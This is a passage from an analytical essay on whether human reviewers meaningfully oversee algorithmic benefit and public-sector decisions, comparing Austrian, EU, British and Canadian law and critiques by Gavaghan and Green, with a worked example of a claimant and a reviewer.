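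AMS planned to make the system compulsory for advisers from January 2021. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority prohibited its use from that date unless AMS had a suitable legal basis. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but it doubted that anyone could enforce them and argued that shorter consultations might lead advisers to adopt the system's result routinely. The Federal Administrative Court sided with AMS that December, reasoning that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention and that whether advisers actually followed the guidelines was a separate matter.

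The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment two weeks after SCHUFA. It held that leaving the final decision to advisers did not take the system outside Article 22, because the separation between the score and the decision might be purely formal. The advisers' training could show that they didn't rely exclusively on the score, but the score might still be decisive. The lower court hadn't established which other factors counted or how much, so it had to hear the case again.

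This test is stricter than checking whether a person took part. Daniel could fail it even if he glanced at Ruth's average as well as the score.

In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS, this time because it found that the advisers were substantively involved. The table shows the main evidence that PPC Land reports.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
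|---|---|---|
| Advisers could depart from the result, and sometimes had to | They had authority | How often they did so |
| They interviewed each jobseeker before the assessment | They had other information | Whether the interview changed their view |
| Training covered motivation, debt, housing and other factors the system ignored | They had relevant skills | Whether they applied them when busy |
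| The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction | Corrections lasted | How many there were |
| AMS tracked corrections so that it could intervene if advisers accepted results routinely | AMS could detect nominal review | What the tracking found |
| A representative in each regional office checked results that advisers doubted | Advisers could get help | How often they asked for it |

Daniel has hardly any of these safeguards, and an agency that adopted them all would probably have better reviews. But the safeguards are mostly evidence of what AMS told advisers to do and how it designed the system. The court said there were no indications that advisers would treat the score as decisive. That seems a weak basis for the ruling, since the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply.

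The system never went into use nationwide, and AMS had to delete everything connected with it in autumn 2020, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The deleted data probably included pilot records that could have shown how advisers treated people just above and below a boundary between groups. By stopping the system, the data protection authority may have led to the loss of the best evidence for its own case.

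Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting continued use of the tool, but in practice there was no tool left to use. Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, said the agency would not revive it and put the value of the lost work at around €2.5 million. The ban had lasted five years even though the agency eventually won, which gives other agencies a good reason to collect evidence of substantive review before a regulator asks for it.

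Neither SCHUFA nor the Austrian case led to a finding that a public body's review was only nominal, because SCHUFA concerned a private company and the Austrian court found the public body's review genuine. Courts in other countries may have made such a finding, so these two cases are a poor guide to how often it happens. Regulators have used SCHUFA against private firms. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant without consent if companies used the score for automated decisions.

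### What the AI Act adds

Whereas Article 22 is about decisions, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people by their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately, much as New Zealand Police's examiners do. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police where it would be disproportionate.

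The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so it probably covers Ruth's risk score. It might not cover the averaging rule, for the same reason that the rule may fall outside New Zealand's Public Service AI Framework.

A screen without a button for changing the result would clearly breach Article 14, and an inspector could prove it by looking at the screen. The design documents and user instructions would show whether the developer had explained the system's limits. Evidence that Daniel clicks without reading would prove much less, because Article 14 requires the developer only to make oversight possible.

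Article 26 comes closer to Daniel's situation. It requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and "support". An agency that had never trained Daniel would be in breach, and its training records would show it. A target of ninety claims a day is harder to judge, because the article doesn't mention time. Ruth could argue that an official who has no time to open the payslips lacks support, but the agency could say that "support" means technical help. Each EU country also decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies, so even a proven breach might not lead to a fine.

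These duties do not apply to benefit agencies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, which would include Ruth's score, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready first. That could help if they define "effectively oversee" as something an inspector can test, such as whether reviewers catch planted errors.

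The GDPR may change too. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that separate proposals to amend it still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

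*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which came into force the same day, sets a parallel test for police and other law enforcement bodies. Under this test, a legal effect is significant only if it is adverse. The police rules might therefore not cover software that cleared a suspect without human review, though the general rules could still cover an automatic benefit award.

The reform made the definition stricter but the consequences milder. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance and Sets Expectations* (2026) quotes the ICO as saying that the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An agency can now usually automate a decision openly, although stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. The agency must tell people about the decision and let them make representations,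 obtain human intervention and contest the result.

This gives agencies less reason to hire an official just to click "accept", but some reason remains, because an agency with a meaningful reviewer doesn't have to provide these safeguards. Even if Ruth could prove that Daniel's involvement was nominal, the decision to refuse her wouldn't automatically be unlawful, and she would gain only the right to have another person look at it.

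The ICO asks whether someone has real influence over the decision before it applies, and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". Daniel has the authority, but it is harder to say he has real influence when his screen doesn't show him the payslips.

The ICO also reads "decision" broadly. In its draft guidance, the word can include a conclusion that influences what someone does next, so a score might qualify, as it did in SCHUFA. British courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, because the Court of Justice decided it after Britain left the EU, but they can take it into account.

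Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice that organisations should monitor whether reviewers routinely agree with the software. If reviewers do so and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the outputs, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated. Agreement alone is therefore not a breach, but an agency with a very low override rate and no record of what its officials examined would struggle to show that their assessment was genuine. In Ruth's case, the best evidence would be Daniel's activity log, his instructions and any reasons he wrote down at the time.

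The blog post predates the new Act, although the ICO says it has long required active involvement rather than a rubber stamp. The ICO published its current guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft on 31 March. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) noted in August that the guidance was still not final. The ICO will use the guidance to prepare a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases. The code should make it easier to argue that a click isn't enough, but ministers can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement. A government that wanted faster benefit decisions could use this power to set a low standard.

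The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) already refers to inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement, but the ICO's clearest examples are the private employers whose managers barely looked at candidates with red scores. These examples show that the ICO can recognise nominal review when it gets access to an organisation, but they aren't findings against a public body.

### Canada's impact levels

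Canada's federal rules avoid most of the argument over "solely" because their scope is wider. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, even if an officer makes the final one. Adding Daniel to the process would not release Ruth's agency from the Directive. Chile's Resolution 372 has a similarly broad scope, but it only recommends disclosure, while the Directive sets requirements for departments.

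A Canadian department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score puts each project at one of four levels. The questions include effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The level also depends on how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. Projects at level 2 or above need peer review, according to Government of Canada guidance (2025).

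Human involvement increases with the level too. At levels 1 and 2, software may decide without a person taking part directly. At levels 3 and 4, people must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision. This uses officials' time sensibly, because a department can automate minor decisions and keep its reviewers for serious ones.

It depends heavily on the score, though. Refusing Ruth's claim looks reversible because she can appeal and receive the missed payments later, but if she loses her home in the meantime, winning the appeal won't get it back. A team that thought only about the payment could reasonably arrive at level 2, which would let the software refuse her claim without Daniel.

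The instructions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* make this worse by directing departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A team that has never studied how its system affects claimants could therefore end up at a lower level than a team that has studied the effects and found them serious. Requiring the highest-scoring option instead would be safer and would give departments a reason to find out the answer.

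Some breaches would be easy to prove. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the final results of the assessment and to update it when a system's functions or scope change. Anyone can notice that an assessment is missing or that its description of the system is out of date. At level 3 or 4, a workflow that sent out refusals without an official's involvement would also be clear evidence of a breach.

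A level 3 system with an official who approved everything would be much harder to challenge. The department could point to a person who made the final decision, and Ruth would need the same logs and written reasons as in New Zealand to show that the person hadn't considered her claim. The Directive is also an instruction to government departments rather than a statute giving claimants rights. If a department ignored it, Ruth probably couldn't rely on the breach alone and would have to ask a court to find the refusal of her claim unfair or unreasonable.

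## The case against relying on individual reviewers

Austrian judges, British regulators and Canadian departments all look for an individual reviewer like Daniel and then ask what that person did. Critics argue that governments rely too heavily on such reviewers. A group of New Zealand researchers warned in 2019 that the promise of a human decision can reassure people without protecting them. Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that officials mostly can't provide the oversight these promises require, and that asking them to do so makes bad software easier to adopt.

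### The regulatory placebo

*Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues, 2019), a study of the predictive models that agencies were using, warned that guarantees of a human in the process could become "regulatory placebos". Gavaghan later chaired the police technology panel that warned about nominal oversight, so the two warnings are not independent.

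People tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right. Gavaghan and colleagues cite decades of research in which experts were about as prone to this as novices and training did little to help. A human reviewer may therefore add only token reassurance, and a rule that reviewers can satisfy by approving decisions unchecked may be "worse than no rule at all".

A useless reviewer does little harm unless the reassurance of having one displaces a protection that would have worked. This could happen under New Zealand's own guidance. Stats NZ asks for more testing and stricter governance where a system has less human oversight, so an agency that adds Daniel as a reviewer may test its software less. The tests it skips might have exposed the problem with back pay.

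Much of the research concerns pilots and drivers, who may have only seconds to take back control. Daniel has more time, even with ninety claims to finish. One of the study's public-service examples also looks weaker now. The study repeats an account of hotline staff in Allegheny County who were tempted to adjust their own estimates to match the software's, but De-Arteaga and colleagues later found that the staff often caught scores that were far too low. The Los Angeles caseworkers who followed a chatbot's wrong answers support the argument better.

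The study doesn't reject human review altogether, and two Court of Appeal cases about supervising offenders after their release help to explain why. In one, the court observed that if a man had become tetraplegic since leaving prison, a risk score based on his past would no longer count against him. Researchers call this the broken-leg problem, after the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a forecast that someone will go to the cinema, which is useless if that person broke a leg that morning. In the other, somebody had made a mistake in a risk calculation that a computer should have done, and the court said it wanted only electronically scored results in future. Daniel can help Ruth by noticing that her back pay is an exception of the broken-leg kind, but not by recalculating the averages.

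Gavaghan and colleagues would therefore give people and software separate jobs. They would let software work alone on tasks where it clearly outperforms people, without a token human check. They thought the accident insurer's automatic approvals had many of this approach's virtues, since staff concentrate on the claims the software can't settle. Plainly poor software is less likely to make officials complacent. The danger comes from software that is reliable enough for officials to stop checking it but still makes serious mistakes, and Ruth's risk score may well be like that.

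Because approving software's output without real review can also be unlawful, the study advised agencies to ask Parliament for express authority to automate, but only where the software was better than a person. The 2026 benefit law largely removes the legal problem for some decisions, regardless of how well the software performs.

### A regulator that can refuse

Giving people a right to a human decision would leave enforcement to those least able to do it. In 2010, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner considered a complaint about a debt collector that automatically passed information to a credit reporter. The Commissioner found a breach and said that someone had to add a note to the record by hand. But the woman who complained couldn't show that the breach had harmed her, as the Privacy Act usually requires. She also couldn't have seen whether the same process was getting hundreds of other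 records wrong.

Gavaghan and colleagues therefore proposed an independent regulator and sketched how it might work with agencies:

1. An agency that wants a new predictive tool, or a new use for an old one, puts the proposal through an internal questionnaire.
2. If the answers reveal problems, the agency revises the proposal and tries again.
3. The agency sends the regulator a report on privacy, human rights and transparency, with a rating of the tool's accuracy.
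4. The regulator accepts the proposal, asks for more information, sets conditions or, in rare cases, refuses permission.
5. The regulator enters the tool in a register, and the agency reports on it every year or every three years.
6. The regulator publishes an annual report listing each tool's inputs and outputs, except where this would help people to cheat.

The questionnaire would resemble one that the benefit ministry had developed with Tim Dare, the philosopher who reviewed its child-risk model. It makes sense to include new uses in the first step because an agency can easily turn a harmless tool into a harmful one. The study gives the example of a screening tool for young offenders, which would have raised quite different ethical questions if officials had used it to choose who went to boot camp.

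The report to the regulator covers accuracy, privacy, human rights and transparency, but it need not show whether officials catch the software's mistakes. That gap is surprising, given the warning that led to the procedure. Ruth's agency could submit a good accuracy rating, mention that an official makes every decision and receive approval. The regulator would have to ask for the results of planted cases or blind rechecks to find out whether Daniel's reviews caught mistakes or only reassured people.

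The researchers considered giving the work to the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission, but worried that neither had the capacity or technical expertise, and that agencies would have to deal with both. They were open to an existing body taking on the role if it received more funding. They preferred a regulator that could demand answers and refuse permission, but did not offer a detailed design. The Algorithm Charter still has no oversight body.

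### Green's two flaws

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, while others stress officials' discretion or require their involvement to be meaningful. He found that people can't perform the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty and controversial software look acceptable without fixing it.

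The second flaw is that a human reviewer can end up taking the blame for the agency's choice of software. Suppose a newspaper reports that the risk score used in Ruth's case is often wrong about people with irregular pay. The agency can truthfully reply that the score is only advice and that a trained official decides every claim. That reply shifts attention from the score to Daniel, who didn't choose it. The company that sold the software can say the same thing. If Ruth then wins her appeal, the file will show that Daniel accepted a wrong recommendation he was free to reject.

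Other researchers describe this as scapegoating. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, responsibility for failures can shift from designers and organisations to individual overseers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that these failures are often outside the person's control because they come from technical decisions about how the person and the software work together. Daniel, for example, didn't design the screen that omits the payslips or set his own target.

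The law can encourage agencies to rely on individual reviewers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act asks developers only to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. An agency could tell Daniel about automation bias in a morning's training and afterwards treat any lapse as his fault. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price call the underlying mistake the MABA-MABA trap, after an old way of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they notice something an algorithm does badly and add a person to make up for it. The paper favours regulating the person and the software together as one system.

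The two flaws Green identifies require different evidence. Experiments can test whether people catch errors. It's much harder to show that a promise of oversight led an agency to adopt software it would otherwise have rejected, and a survey of policies can't show that. Chilean officials did present their child-risk score as a support for professional judgement, which is the kind of reassurance Green has in mind, but they might have adopted the score without offering it. The argument for the second flaw is also weaker if the first is only partly true, because the public has some reason to feel reassured where officials catch most serious errors.

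Newer software may strengthen Green's case. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that people can oversee a narrow tool because they only have to judge whether its output makes sense given what they know of the wider context. General-purpose AI can do the analysis itself. An officer who asks it to read 5,000 messages and summarise the evidence must either trust the summary or read the messages, which takes the time the software was supposed to save. This argument is slightly overstated, because checking can be much quicker than doing the work. If the summary cites six messages, the officer can read those six, although she still won't know about any relevant messages the software left out.

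### Evidence and approval before adoption

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm in the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

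Ruth's agency would first have to explain why it needs a risk score to decide whether someone's income is under $900. It might have no good answer, since the score estimates the chance of overpayment and the legal test is income. If it did have a good answer, it would then have to test officials on realistic claims, with their usual screens and targets, and publish how many wrong recommendations they caught and how many correct ones they overturned. Elected representatives could then approve the score, reject it or tell the agency to improve the screen.

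Green's procedure puts the burden of proof on the agency, which must show beforehand that people in Daniel's position would notice a mistake. Under most of the rules in New Zealand, Chile and Europe, Ruth finds out after a refusal that something may have gone wrong and has to try to show that Daniel didn't look. Green's procedure also makes rejection a normal result, whereas Gavaghan and colleagues expected their regulator to refuse permission only rarely.

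The two proposals could work together. A regulator has the expertise to judge whether a test was realistic, which members of a legislature probably lack. But whether a country should score its benefit claimants is partly a political question, and a regulator has no particular authority to decide it.

### How far the replies go

An agency that read both critiques might remove Daniel. The first objection to doing so is that the law may require an official to decide. This limits what an agency can do but doesn't answer the critiques, because Parliament can change the law, and an official who approves recommendations without examining them may not satisfy it anyway.

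A deeper version of the reply is that the state owes people a human decision however accurate the software is. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) examines the idea that each case should be judged on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this kind of justice. Ruth's score is based on comparing her with past claimants, so improving the model would not make the score an assessment of her own case. Crootof and colleagues list roles for a person besides correcting errors, including justifying decisions, protecting dignity and adding friction to a process.

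This does answer the objection that a reviewer is worthless unless the error rate falls, but it doesn't justify Daniel's click, which gives Ruth no more individual consideration than the software did. The principle is also hard to turn into a rule. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that no jurisdiction had precisely defined such a right. Applying the principle may also harm other people, since a government that insisted on review as poor as Reviewer B's would have to defend 38 extra mistakes in every 1,000 claims to the people affected. The government might do better to guarantee everyone a proper hearing on appeal, when there are fewer cases and more time for each.

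The Allegheny case offers a different reply to Green, because staff there often did what he says people can't do. Their example disproves his claim in its most general form, and Green discusses it himself. But an agency relying on it would need to show that its own staff had similar information, time and experience, which is the kind of evidence Green asks for. In 2025 he was still describing the opposite conditions, with overseers on "a tight schedule", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

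Institutions can also give false reassurance. Gavaghan and colleagues recount that a risk assessment system in Washington, D.C. ran for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court, partly because people had long assumed that somebody had rigorously validated it. Democratic approval can be hasty. New Zealand's Parliament approved wider benefit automation in 2026 without a select committee hearing, so the law received little of the scrutiny Green wants.

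This is a serious objection to both proposals, though it doesn't show that individual reviewers are a better safeguard. A poor approval is easier to find than poor reviewing. A journalist can read one published test and notice that it covered only twelve easy claims, but would need the agency's logs to learn that Daniel clicked through two hundred refusals. The objection does mean that approval should expire, and that the agency should repeat the tests when the software, the staff or their workload changes.

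A more practical worry for small states is the work of checking every system. In 2019, Gavaghan and colleagues thought checking the algorithms already in use might not be especially onerous, because the government had found so few. The 2026 survey counted 167 AI uses in operation. If each took one expert three weeks to check, all of them would take about 500 weeks, or eleven working years. If only a fifth were risky enough to need a full check, the work would take a little over two years. Screening them by risk first, as New Zealand already does for hazardous substances, would therefore greatly reduce the work.

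Finding even two such experts may be difficult when private firms also want them. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a discussion paper from the New Zealand think tank Maxim Institute, suggests working with aligned countries and seconding key AI staff internationally. That could help with technical questions, but a visiting expert is unlikely to know how New Zealand benefit law treats back pay. Being small has some advantages, since one regulator can know every large agency, whereas a court-based system works poorly where few cases reach a judge. The shortage of staff limits how many systems a state can check, so it might be a reason to have fewer systems, but it doesn't justify letting agencies run the rest unchecked.

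### Three policies compared

A government that takes the critiques seriously can test its reviewers, automate openly or do without the algorithm.

| Policy | What the agency must do | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human review and test it | Show that officials correct more errors than they introduce, and repeat the tests | An outside body with access to logs and complete files | Testing is expensive, and results go out of date |
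| Automate openly, with strong appeals | Publish the error rate, tell each person that software decided, and offer a quick human appeal | A regulator for the software, and appeal officers for individual cases | People who don't appeal get no human review |
| Don't use the algorithm | Decide cases without it, and measure officials' own errors | The existing appeal bodies, ombudsman and courts | Officials may be slow, inconsistent or biased |

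*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) warns against the common mistake of concluding that a person should oversee AI because it is unreliable, without also showing that the person would do better. Abandoning software or removing officials because they make mistakes likewise requires showing that the alternative would be better.

Arithmetic can help with the choice between the first two policies. Let d be the share of wrongful refusals that reviewers catch before the decision goes out, and s the share of wrongly refused people who win if they appeal. Suppose a₁ of them appeal under the present system and a₂ would appeal under open automation. Automation then corrects more wrongful refusals if

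a₂s > d + (1 − d)a₁s

Human review corrects the wrongful refusals that reviewers catch, plus those that people overturn on appeal after a reviewer has missed them. Suppose 10% of wrongly refused people appeal now and 80% of those who appeal win. If reviewers catch 30% of wrongful refusals, open automation would have to raise the appeal rate to about 45% to correct as many. If reviewers catch only 5%, an appeal rate of about 16% would be enough.

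Clear notices and a simple form could plausibly raise appeals from 10% to 16%, but a rise to 45% would be extraordinary. Open automation could therefore help people like Ruth if it replaced a reviewer who approves almost everything, but it would probably hurt them if it replaced a fairly good one. An agency can't tell which kind of reviewer it has without measuring d. The formula leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, which would favour automation, and the weeks that successful appellants spend without money, which would favour review. Paying claimants until their appeals end would reduce that hardship, but the agency would never recover some of the money.

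Automating decisions openly also requires what Gavaghan and colleagues call a "right to know", because people can't ask for a human unless they know that software made the decision. They pointed to New Zealand's court fines legislation as a possible model. It lets officials approve software that sets payment arrangements, but only if the software is reasonably reliable and people can have an authorised person review the result "without undue delay". This model works better for a payment plan, which a person can easily redo, than for a decision about whether a family loses its rent money.

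An agency could combine the policies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that managers set a system's aims and review its overall results, that staff monitor it for exceptions, and that a person approve each decision above a certain value or affecting vulnerable people. Reviewing overall results costs the least per case but reveals harm to individuals late. Ruth might fall behind on her rent months before a regulator's annual report showed that software had mishandled back pay.

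Dropping an algorithm makes the most sense where reviewers can't catch its errors and the people affected can't appeal. Chile's ranked list of children came close to meeting both conditions, because families with low scores usually received no visit and no decision they could appeal. Neither planted cases nor a better appeal form would reveal the children the list missed. But without the score, local offices would have had to rely on alerts from teachers, nurses and other professionals, who also miss children.
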